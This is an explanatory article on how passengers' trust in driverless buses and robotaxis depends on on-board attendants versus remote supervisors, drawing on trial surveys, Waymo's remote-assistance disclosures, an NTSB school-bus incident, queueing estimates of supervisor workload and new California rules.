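Bus passengers can usually see who is in charge. In most public trials, driverless shuttles and buses still carry an attendant (whom researchers also call an operator, steward or safety driver) who takes over when the system can't handle a situation. Running without staff on board could cut costs and allow more frequent services. If the attendant moves to a control room, the oversight might be just as effective, but passengers would no longer see it.

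### What 88% of minibus passengers agreed with

In 2023, a 15-seat self-driving minibus ran on public roads between an Oxfordshire business park and Didcot's railway station, with an operator at the wheel. Adeel, Gangoiti and colleagues surveyed its passengers for *Passenger Experiences Onboard the Mi-Link Autonomous Bus Services* (2024). Of the 115 who answered the questions about safety, 88% agreed with the statement "I felt safe on the autonomous minibus because there was a human operator onboard".

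Passengers clearly valued the operator, but we can't tell from this how many would have felt unsafe without one. The statement combines two claims, that the passenger felt safe and that the operator was the reason. Someone who would have felt just as safe on an unstaffed bus has no good answer, since disagreeing could suggest that she felt unsafe. The operator also wasn't the only source of reassurance. The same share, 88%, agreed that they felt safe when the minibus travelled at low speed, and 72% felt safe at high speed.

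A larger Scottish trial ran full-size buses on a 22-kilometre route near Edinburgh at up to 80 km/h, with a safety driver at the wheel and a second member of staff looking after passengers. Fonzone, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *How Autonomous Bus Trials Affect Passengers' Views*, surveyed 490 passengers in 2023. While 95% felt that the bus drove safely, only 38% of the 415 who answered a further question would have felt comfortable with no staff on board.

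These answers are consistent, because passengers judged the driving while a trained driver sat ready to correct it. They may have trusted the bus only with that driver aboard, or trusted its driving completely and wanted staff for other reasons. The wider public might be even warier, because 83% of respondents in Scotland had come to try out the technology, and 63% in Oxfordshire said they were often among the first to try new technologies.

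### What passengers learned from takeovers

Adeel and colleagues also interviewed 12 passengers, none of whom had felt unsafe. One wasn't "even slightly worried" because the driver was doing "all the complicated bits". He trusted the driver, and wanted to see the bus drive itself more of the time before he rode without a driver.

Another passenger estimated that the driver took control 60% of the time. He said that if he had never ridden on the minibus, he wouldn't have been too bothered about boarding one with no driver, but after watching the takeovers he would be slightly more nervous. The operator's interventions had made passengers trust the operator more and the system less.

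Passengers can reasonably base their trust on the attendant's takeovers, since each one is evidence of how the bus might cope alone. They would lose much of this evidence if the attendant moved to a control room. When a remote assistant tells a stationary bus how to get past a parked van, the people on board may notice only a short wait. They could then trust the bus more than before, although it needs just as much help.

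Takeovers are an imperfect guide because a cautious operator may step in when the bus would have managed. Passengers also misjudge who is driving. Nine of the 12 interviews came from the first phase of the trial, when the only signal was a beep that some people missed, and one passenger could tell only by looking at the driver. The project later added a screen that showed when the minibus was driving itself. Engineers also improved the system between phases, so later passengers might have described fewer takeovers.

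Sudden stops seem to have a similar effect. In *Rider trust and the role of the operator in automated shuttles*, Carriero, Crabtree and colleagues (2020) surveyed 70 people before they rode a shuttle at the University of Utah and 236 people afterward. Those who had experienced an emergency stop rated the ride worse, had less confidence in the shuttle's displays, and saw more need for the operator to intervene. Repeat riders had a better opinion of the ride, but the correlation was weak (0.16, where 1 is perfect), and people who disliked their first ride were presumably less likely to take another.

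Watching a safety operator can also increase passengers' confidence in the bus. Fonzone and colleagues cite Spanish research suggesting that people who ride with an operator become more willing to try an unstaffed service. The effect may depend on how much the operator has to do. A passenger who sees the operator sit idle for the whole journey has good reason to think the bus can run without one.

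### An attendant's other jobs

Attendants on automated shuttles do more than intervene in the driving. *Understanding Operator Influence in Automated Urban Shuttle Buses and Recommendations for Future Development* (2022) identifies six roles they fill, based on interviews with five attendants from shuttle projects in the Bavarian towns of Kelheim and Kronach and a total of 12 hours riding with three of them.

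| Role | What the attendant does |
|---|---|
| Traffic controller | Waves hesitant drivers past and asks people not to park in the way |
| Technician | Cleans the sensors and removes small obstacles |
| "Driver" | Watches the road and steers the shuttle back onto its route with a joystick |
| "Psychologist" | Calms passengers who are nervous about their first ride |
| Informant | Explains why the shuttle has stopped and how it works |
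| Supervisor | Makes sure that passengers wear seat belts and don't eat or drink |

Better technology would reduce some of the attendant's work. The shuttles ran in manual mode about half the time, and a shuttle that could steer round a badly parked car would need less help from a technician or driver. It would also stop less often, so the informant would have less to explain. Attendants might still need to calm people down, because a first-time passenger may be nervous even on a shuttle that drives perfectly. One attendant asks passengers whether this is their first time on the autonomous bus and replies "me too" when they say yes.

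Passengers don't seem to think of reassurance as the attendant's job. In the Bavarian study's online questionnaire, 55% of the 40 respondents chose informant as the attendant's central role, 22.5% chose supervisor, and only 5% chose guardian. The attendants, however, all stressed how much their presence mattered to anxious passengers. People asked to imagine a ride without an attendant may therefore forget that the attendant's presence would have helped them.

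In the same questionnaire, 68% said they would use the shuttle without an attendant and 24% said they wouldn't. (Fewer than 40 people must have answered, since 68% of 40 isn't a whole number. The percentages would fit 25 respondents.) The 68% is much higher than the 38% in Scotland, but people can use a shuttle without feeling comfortable on it. The respondents were also young, with a median age of 24, and the researchers had recruited many of them through a university newsletter.

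In Utah, Carriero and colleagues filmed 19 repeat riders and found that the operator spent more time talking with riders than doing anything else. The operator was also deliberately trying to build their trust. Ratings from staffed trials therefore partly measure how good the attendant is with people and may not hold for the same shuttle without an attendant.

According to the road-safety organisation RoadSafe, the safety driver in the Scottish trial monitored the technology while a "Captain" took tickets and answered questions, to show what a bus might be like once its one member of staff could leave the cab. Passengers rated the helpfulness of the staff more highly than anything else about the bus or the service, including punctuality and seats. A bus company could keep the Captain on board once the bus no longer needed a driver, but it would save less money.

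Attendants can also spoil the experience. Some Bavarian passengers couldn't understand why an autonomous bus had a man in it, and one Oxfordshire passenger was disappointed that whenever he looked, the driver was driving, which made it seem "just an ordinary bus".

### Sixteen passengers and no steward

Luger-Bazinger, Zankl and colleagues (2021) ran the rides for *Factors Influencing and Contributing to Perceived Safety of Passengers during Driverless Shuttle Rides* on a closed track near Salzburg because Austrian rules require a steward on public roads. Sixteen volunteers, 13 of them men, each took four rides. The track was 150 metres long, and an uninterrupted ride lasted about 90 seconds.

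On the first ride, the passenger was alone. On the second, an actor got on, played loud music, sat too close and waved his arms. On the third, there were more passengers than the shuttle could carry, and they had to decide whether to squeeze in or wait. On the fourth, the shuttle stopped abruptly between stops with up to six people inside. If nobody had contacted the control room after a minute, the passengers heard an announcement about a technical problem, and the shuttle set off again after about six minutes.

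After each ride, passengers rated how safe they had felt. They chose "very safe" 73% of the time and "safe" 27% of the time, and never chose "less safe" or "not safe".

The passengers had good reason to feel safe. Before the rides, the researchers told them that the shuttle had a video and audio link to a control room, that someone would supervise the rides, and that an emergency button would stop the shuttle at once. The passengers couldn't see the control room, but some said they had felt safe partly because they trusted it. Because all the passengers knew about the remote supervision, the study doesn't show how people would feel with no human in charge.

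The passengers also made 45 suggestions for increasing their sense of safety, and almost half concerned contact with the control room. The share was 33% after the ride with the actor and 73% after the sudden stop. The shuttle already had a link to the control room, but several passengers wanted a better one, with clearer announcements and a faster connection. One wanted a steward on board the whole time.

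All the passengers said they would use the link if the vehicle stopped unexpectedly. Eleven would use it in an emergency or if another passenger harassed them, but only five would use it to ask about the route or timetable. Passengers apparently wanted someone available when things went wrong more than they wanted company.

Luger-Bazinger and colleagues conclude that readily available contact would significantly increase perceived safety. That is plausible, but they counted how often passengers suggested it and didn't compare rides with better and worse contact. The sample is also too small to rule out a minority who would feel unsafe. If one in six such volunteers would, a group of 16 would still include none of them about 5% of the time. Passengers also had little to fear on a track with no traffic, and at least one realised that the annoying man was an actor.

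### The minute-taker in Berlin

In *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2020) kept the steward on board but disguised the steward's role. Their 119 respondents took 62 rides, lasting 37 minutes on average, around an office campus in Berlin. The shuttle shared the road with cars, cyclists and pedestrians but never went faster than 13 km/h.

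Passengers could see two members of the research team on board. One interviewed them, and the researchers introduced the other as a "minute writer". Passengers didn't know that the minute writer was the steward, who was supervising the shuttle and could take control. They also saw a button for contacting a control room. The researchers encouraged them to try the shuttle's controls, but this button wasn't active during the rides. Some passengers may have believed a remote supervisor was available when none was.

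So the passengers rode with no apparent driver, though other people were visibly present. In Brennan-Marquez and colleagues' terms, the shuttle was faux automation, because a person was in the loop without seeming to be. It is hard to say how many passengers believed that nobody was driving. Several remarked that there was no driver or that nobody was steering. But if a parked bicycle blocked the way, the steward had to move it or steer round it by hand, which would have looked odd to passengers who thought the steward was only there to take minutes.

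Passengers weren't very worried. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 6 (extremely), they averaged 1.7 for their own safety and 2.6 for that of other road users. Their reasons included the low speed, smooth driving and quiet campus, and some doubted they would feel the same at 50 km/h in traffic.

Passengers pressed the emergency button on 28 of the 62 rides. They said they wanted to see what the shuttle would do, and the interviewer had told them they could press it. Nordhoff and colleagues suggest that passengers may also have felt some responsibility for a vehicle that nobody seemed to be supervising. If so, removing the attendant could lead some passengers to supervise the vehicle themselves, but curiosity explains the button presses equally well.

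### Fear of a crash and fear of other passengers

A passenger alone on a driverless bus may fear a crash or the people who board later. Seredynski, Nielsen and colleagues (2023) call the first concern safety and the second security in *Benefits and Challenges of Integration of High-Capacity Autonomous Buses to Public Transport Operations*, which reports on two projects with full-size buses.

In one project, 22 people from two Swedish cities rode a self-driving bus around a test course at up to 35 km/h. The driver's seat was empty, and a safety driver sat in the front passenger seat. Most found the bus's driving trustworthy, but they expected to feel less secure on a bus with no authority figure, especially at night.

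In the other project, 51 people rode a bus that seemed to drive itself while a human driver hid behind dark panels and curtains. Only one suspected this. All but one of the passengers said they would be willing to use such buses, though 22% of those willing said it would depend on how the technology developed. Only 3.7% named lower safety as a drawback of automation. Far more (43%) thought that having no driver would increase the risk of things like violence or pickpocketing by other passengers, and 69% expected emergencies to be harder to handle. The passengers' trust in the driving should be treated with some caution because a human was driving, but their concern about other passengers doesn't depend on who drove.

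A remote supervisor can help with both the fear of a crash and the fear of being threatened on board. The supervisor could prevent a crash without speaking to anyone on board, even if the passengers had never heard of the control room. To help someone who is being threatened, the supervisor has to notice the threat or receive a call, and can then speak over the loudspeaker and send help. An attendant is already there, and may deter trouble just by being visible.

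All but one of the 51 participants agreed that it was important to be able to contact a control centre. In group discussions, they thought digital support would probably be enough in the daytime, but agreed that it wouldn't be enough for someone travelling alone, especially at night. Seredynski and colleagues say extra experiments confirmed this, but only two people rode alone in them, plus one who rode alone at night. The conclusion therefore rests mainly on what people imagined in a discussion. It is still believable, because control room staff can't physically intervene between passengers.

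The Scottish survey fits this distinction. Men and women were about equally likely to say that the bus drove safely, but women were significantly less likely to feel comfortable with no staff on board. Fonzone and colleagues suggest that women may be thinking more of antisocial behaviour than of the technology. They also cite a Spanish shuttle trial with 1,062 participants, in which women were more satisfied than men but more reluctant to ride alone.

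Riding alone can also be reassuring. In a German study they cite, 65 passengers on a shuttle with a hidden driver generally preferred to ride alone, and some of the Berlin passengers disliked the idea of sharing a small cabin with 11 others. Riding alone removes the fear of other passengers but leaves nobody to help if a stranger gets on. Luger-Bazinger and colleagues used an actor to test only a mild version of this problem, on a very short ride with a control room nearby.

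Some passengers need an attendant for practical reasons. Five people with visual impairments took part in the hidden-driver project, and a common fear among them was that the bus wouldn't give them enough time to get off, because no driver would notice that they needed longer. They also couldn't use a touchscreen without tactile or spoken feedback, and a button for calling the control room is little use to passengers who can't find it.

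One Berlin passenger pointed out that some subways already run without drivers, and another compared trusting the shuttle to trusting an aeroplane. Airliners are a poor comparison because they carry a crew. Clayton, Parkhurst and colleagues (2024) note in *Passenger experiences of an Autonomous Bus service* that driverless metros have been common for decades, but that buses have to share open streets with other road users. That difference affects the risk of a crash more than the risk from other passengers, and Luger-Bazinger and colleagues cite research in which a lack of staff also troubled people on automated trains.

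### Comparing an attendant with a control room

The trials can't show how much trust passengers lose when the attendant moves to a control room. Most of the samples were small, and everyone in them had chosen to ride. None of the researchers assigned passengers at random to ride with or without an attendant, and the vehicles, speeds and questions also varied.

| Trial | Who was on board to supervise | What passengers could tell |
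|---|---|---|
| Oxfordshire (Adeel and colleagues) | An operator at the wheel | They could see the operator and some of the takeovers |
| Scotland (Fonzone and colleagues) | A safety driver, with a second staff member for passengers | They could see both |
| Salzburg (Luger-Bazinger and colleagues) | Nobody | They knew that a control room was supervising |
| Berlin (Nordhoff and colleagues) | A steward posing as a minute-taker | They saw two researchers and no driver |
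| Swedish test course (Seredynski and colleagues) | A safety driver in a passenger seat | They saw an empty driver's seat |
| Hidden-driver bus (Seredynski and colleagues) | A driver behind panels | Nearly all believed that there was no driver |

Passengers reported a high sense of safety in every row of the table. The simplest explanation is that people who volunteer for a trial expect its organisers to keep them safe, whether or not an attendant is on board.

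Seredynski and colleagues came closest to testing remote support. On some rides with the hidden driver, the bus stood idle for a long time and its doors failed to open. One group of 14 got no explanation. For another group of 11, the control centre made a video call during the delay, and opened the doors remotely after an actor posing as a passenger reported the fault. The published percentages combine everyone's answers, so readers can't compare the two groups to see whether the calls reassured people.

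Choice experiments can vary the attendant while keeping everything else the same, and one of them had the opposite result to the bus trials. In *Taking the self-driving bus*, 282 people in the Netherlands and Germany chose between hypothetical trips by self-driving and ordinary bus, and having a steward on board made the self-driving bus less popular. Respondents may have taken the steward as a sign that the bus couldn't operate safely alone, much as a label saying that a human supervised an AI may have made readers trust an investment report less. They were also choosing from a description, with no real ride to be nervous about. *Transit user perceptions of driverless buses*, a survey of regular transit users in Philadelphia, also considered the effect of having an employee on board. Clayton and colleagues cite it as evidence that acceptance depends partly on an operator's presence.

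Clayton and colleagues also report that passengers in an earlier Berlin trial preferred supervision from an external control room, but do not say whether they preferred it to a steward or to no supervision. The Bavarian researchers asked what should replace the attendant, offering a human on a video link, a hologram, a robot and a chatbot. The human and the hologram were the most popular. Some people wanted a real person who could react in an emergency, while others liked the hologram because it would be visibly present in the shuttle. A remote human on a small screen can react in an emergency but has little visible presence.

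A new test vehicle could allow a fairer comparison. *A Wizard-of-Oz Shuttle as an Experimental Platform* (Dargahi Nobari, Motal and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-seat shuttle whose driver sits behind a wall. For ethical reasons, the researchers tell passengers that a driver is on board, but passengers can't see or speak to the driver during the ride. They watch the road ahead on three monitors.

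Researchers could randomly assign passengers to ride in a vehicle whose driver sits behind a wall, with an attendant in the cabin, a control room that answers calls, or neither. The same person would drive every time, so any difference in trust beyond chance would come from the attendant or the control room, not the driving. Night rides would be especially informative, because people most doubt at night that a remote human would be enough. The experiment would probably underestimate the fear of a crash, because every passenger would know about the driver.

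## What a remote supervisor can do, and what users are told

When a driverless vehicle no longer has an attendant on board, someone in a control room may take over part of the attendant's job. That person might monitor the vehicle, send it guidance or drive it remotely. A passenger who knows only that "a human supervises this vehicle" can't tell which of these the person does.

### Monitoring, assistance and driving

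A remote monitor watches one vehicle or a fleet for signs of trouble. She might keep vehicles away from a flooded street, or see one passenger threatening another and call the police. She is unlikely to prevent a sudden crash, because by the time she notices a child running into the road, the vehicle will already have braked or failed to brake.

A remote assistant advises a driverless vehicle but doesn't drive it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares this role to a dispatcher helping a human driver with, for example, an unusual road closure. An assistant can free a stuck vehicle or correct its interpretation of a scene. But an assistant who works only on request can't correct a mistake that the vehicle hasn't detected. Risk-contingent AI agents have the same weakness.

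A remote driver can rescue a vehicle whose software can't find a way forward, but depends on a video link and can also cause a crash. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, citing the news site Electrek, describes five collisions that followed remote takeovers of Tesla robotaxis. One car hit a parked SUV at about 0.4 mph and another hit a metal fence at 8 mph. These collisions don't show that people drive worse than the software, because remote drivers take over when the car is already in difficulty and Tesla doesn't disclose how often they do.

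Aurora was answering Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven American companies in February 2026 about their remote staff. The table combines the companies' letters with *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report Markey's office published in March. The last column shows how long a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the remote worker.

| Company | The most a remote worker can do | Where they work | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
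|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a driving choice | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Suggest or approve a path | Nevada | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Advise | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Drive at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Advise, or move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
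| Zoox | Suggest a path | United States | At worst 333 |

Waymo says it has used the 2 mph tool only in training. Its assistants don't continuously watch the cars, and their advice isn't intended to prevent imminent collisions. Zoox's staff monitor its fleet but give guidance only when a vehicle requests it.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes a vehicle that followed bad advice.

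On January 12, 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed it, and nobody crashed.

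The car had correctly stopped, so the human's answer made the outcome worse. A vehicle can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. Rejecting a wrong answer to a factual question is harder, because the vehicle sent the question to resolve its own uncertainty.

Markey's office suggests that the assistant may have lacked a US driver's license or seen outdated images. The lack of a license seems an unlikely explanation, since the Waymo staff without US licenses work in the Philippines. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

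### What a passenger has to believe

To trust a remote supervisor, a passenger has to believe that she is competent enough to recognise a school bus with its lights flashing, that she is alert, and that she is not busy with another vehicle. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, and May Mobility's take ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. Neither company's letter shows how often tired staff make mistakes.

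The supervisor also needs the authority and means to deal with the problem. Tesla's remote staff can talk to riders and unlock the doors. Motional's remote assistants can see outside the vehicle but have no access to cameras or microphones in the cabin, so they wouldn't notice one passenger threatening another. Motional's passengers can call for human support through the Uber app or a screen in the car, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. This gives them the contact that shuttle passengers wanted, if they can use it.

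The communication link must work too. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would be dangerous for remote assistance. Waymo's overseas staff receive signals 100 milliseconds later than its American staff. That extra delay could matter to someone steering a moving car, but it would make little difference to someone deciding whether a parked van will move.

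If the supervisor lacks any of these things, the others may not help. Even an excellent supervisor can do nothing if the link is broken, and an alert one can't brake if she can only suggest a route.

Passengers can check almost none of this from their seats, so they also have to trust the operator to be honest. A control-room button may be inactive, as in the Berlin shuttle trial. The statement "a human supervises this vehicle" can mislead even when it is true, because it omits how many other vehicles that person supervises.

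### One supervisor and 36 vehicles

Suppose one supervisor handles requests from a fleet. Each vehicle needs help at random, once every two hours on average, and each request takes her three minutes on average. She can therefore handle 20 requests an hour. The average time a vehicle waits before she starts on its request is

W = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

where λ is the number of requests per hour from the whole fleet and μ is the number she can handle per hour. With 20 vehicles, λ is 10 and μ is 20, so W is 10 / (20 × 10), or 0.05 hours, which is three minutes.

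| Vehicles | Requests per hour | Share of time she is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 30 | 15 | 75% | 9 minutes |
| 36 | 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |

Going from 30 vehicles to 36 increases requests by only a fifth but triples the wait, because the supervisor's spare capacity falls from five requests an hour to two. With 36 vehicles, about one request in eight would wait over an hour. With 40, requests would arrive as fast as she could handle them, and the queue would tend to keep growing. In all these cases, a human supervises every vehicle, and she may be equally skilled and conscientious.

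The formula describes what mathematicians call an M/M/1 queue. It assumes that:

- requests arrive independently of one another, at a constant average rate
- handling times vary randomly in a particular way (an exponential distribution), with many short ones and a few long ones
- the supervisor takes requests one at a time, in order, without breaks
- no vehicle withdraws its request
- the system has run long enough for the average to settle

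The result for 36 vehicles is sensitive to these assumptions. The formula uses a constant rate of 18 requests an hour, even when several vehicles are stuck. If a stuck vehicle made no new requests until someone helped it, the average wait would be about 9 minutes instead of 27.

Sharing work also shortens the wait considerably. If ten supervisors answered requests from 360 vehicles in a single queue, each would still be busy 90% of the time, but the average wait would be only about two minutes. Waymo uses a shared pool, where an assistant who finishes one request becomes available for the next vehicle. Passengers would therefore need to know more than a company's ratio of vehicles to staff to estimate the wait.

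### The San Francisco blackout

A shared pool works well when requests are independent, but on December 20, 2025, many Waymos needed help for the same reason. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. As Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The surge in requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

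The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three vehicles got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, who called it an "operational management failure" and said it didn't appear to be a software failure in the cars.

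Companies often point out that their vehicles can reach a safe state without a remote human, usually by pulling over or stopping. That is reassuring if one car loses its connection, but much less so if hundreds stop at once. Waymo responded in part by giving its cars more information about power outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It tried to improve safety partly by reducing the cars' requests for human help.

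### What the companies disclosed

Waymo told Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. About half its assistants were in the Philippines, though only staff in the United States handled collisions and other complex emergencies. Waymo (2026) repeats the staff and fleet figures in a public explanation of remote assistance, so passengers can look them up.

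The figures come to about 43 vehicles per assistant. If Waymo's cars made requests as often as those in the queue example, and each request took three minutes, even 70 people couldn't keep up. But Waymo says a typical interaction lasts seconds. If each took 30 seconds, the assistants would be busy less than a fifth of the time. The ratio is therefore not evidence of poor supervision unless we also know how often the cars make requests and how long each one takes.

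All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Waymo and May Mobility called the information commercially confidential. Waymo also argued that the raw number of help requests is a poor measure of how well the car drives, because the car resolves most of them before a person answers. That is a fair objection to using requests to measure autonomy, but the number would still help show how busy the staff are, especially alongside the share of requests that people answer and the longest waits.

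Waymo and Motional offered other evidence. Waymo said that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance in 2025, with a multi-day visit to one of its centres. Motional said that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near-miss, and that help with unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. This drop suggests that its vehicles got better at getting round such obstacles, but it doesn't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

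### California's new rules

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants. The rules, adopted in April, also require companies to respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.

Another law, SB 1246, followed in September and takes effect on July 1, 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), companies will need enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. Remote drivers will have to be in the United States and hold a license valid in California. An earlier version applied similar location and license rules to remote assistants, according to the office of Senator Cortese, the bill's sponsor. The summary of the final law mentions only drivers, so Waymo can apparently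 keep its assistants in the Philippines.

An earlier version of the bill also required one remote worker for every three vehicles. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticised this ratio for ignoring how often vehicles need help. In the queue example, it would cut the average wait to about 15 seconds but leave the supervisor idle more than 92% of the time, the sort of job that worried the National Research Council in 1983. The summary of the final law mentions no fixed ratio.

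Communications capacity alone would not have prevented the San Francisco backlog if too few people were available to answer. A limit on response times would address the problem more directly, and companies could meet it by hiring staff, sharing work between centres or building vehicles that need less help. The new law requires companies to report how they respond to fleetwide emergencies and stalled vehicles, and the state will publish summaries. Passengers may learn more about how a company handles these incidents than about how long they will usually wait for a remote assistant.

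### How people react to remote staff

CleanTechnica's *Waymo's Fully Autonomous Vehicles Have Fleet Response Agents in the Philippines* (2026) describes a debate in Washington that intensified after Waymo confirmed in February 2026 that some of its assistants were in the Philippines. Politicians questioned how autonomous the cars really were and whether overseas staff made them less safe. These objections don't show how passengers felt. Waymo's fleet kept growing after the disclosure, from about 3,000 vehicles in February to 4,000 in December, but this is weak evidence that passengers accepted the remote staff. The company decides how many cars to run, and many passengers may never have heard about the disclosure.

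Learning that a human is involved may reassure people or disturb them. A passenger who thought that no human was involved, a case of faux automation, might be glad that someone can help. She might also conclude that the car is less capable than she believed, or object to a stranger watching her. A remotely operated robot in someone's home could reveal far more to a stranger than Expensify's receipts did.

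Acceptance may therefore depend heavily on what remote staff can see. Waymo's assistants check whether cars are occupied or dirty, which presumably requires a view of the cabin, while Motional's can't see inside. A home robot's operator would need to see the room to do the work, so the manufacturer couldn't solve the privacy problem just by blocking the cameras.

Kaszas and Roberts (2023), in *Comfort with varying levels of human supervision in self-driving cars*, analysed a survey of 27,565 people across the European Union. In September 2019, interviewers asked them how comfortable they would feel in a fully automated vehicle under three levels of outside human supervision. Comfort tended to fall as supervision decreased, though by different amounts in different countries. The gap in comfort between men and women also widened with less supervision, which fits the results of the Scottish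 bus trial. Concern about data privacy was an important predictor of comfort at every level.

These respondents were imagining a vehicle and were told how it was supervised, so the survey doesn't capture how someone would react to discovering remote staff after months of riding. Kaszas and Roberts also compared amounts of supervision but not its quality, and the Salzburg and Swedish trials didn't measure how well the control room worked, so none of this evidence links a supervisor's measured performance to people's willingness to ride.

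Researchers could study that link by telling randomly chosen passengers how quickly and accurately a control room had answered past requests, then offering them a ride. If passengers were as likely to board after hearing about a bad record as a good one, having a supervisor would probably matter more to them than how well she performed.

### Telling passengers why the shuttle has stopped

Passengers may first become aware of remote assistance when their vehicle stops for no obvious reason. In *Transparent internal human-machine interfaces in highly automated shuttles*, Brandt, Wilbrink and Oehl of the German Aerospace Center tested what an onboard screen should tell passengers. They asked 49 people to imagine riding a shuttle through Berlin to visit a friend. In the scenario, a car blocked the road and the shuttle stopped.

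Each participant saw pictures of five versions of the screen in random order. The simplest version gave no information about the stop, and each more detailed version added one more item. After each version, participants rated how well they could understand and predict the shuttle's behaviour.

| What the screen added | Average understanding |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the stop | 2.78 |
| "Obstacle detected" | 3.39 |
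| A request sent to technical assistance | 3.56 |
| The expected delay | 3.86 |
| The current and next steps in the remote support | 4.13 |

The fullest version scored significantly higher than the bare one. Adding the cause of the stop raised the score most, and it was the only addition that significantly improved on the version before it. Adding that the shuttle had requested help raised the score by only 0.17. Passengers may still care about human help, because "technical assistance" could mean a computer. They also already knew about the obstacle, so there may have been less left to explain.

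Participants considered the current time, the arrival time and the expected delay more important when asked to imagine being late for an appointment.

The experiment shows that a few words can make a stop easier to understand, though no participant was in a real stopped shuttle. Participants also saw every version and may have guessed the experiment's purpose. Brandt and colleagues didn't test whether better understanding led to more trust. They suggest that passengers, who have no part in the driving, may instead base their trust on experience and their opinion of the developer.

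Telling passengers how long they will wait for help is useful only if the operator can predict the delay. With one supervisor and 36 vehicles, a screen could correctly show an average wait of 27 minutes, but one passenger might get help at once while another is still waiting after an hour. The operator could give each passenger a better estimate by counting the requests ahead of theirs, and update it if the supervisor falls behind.
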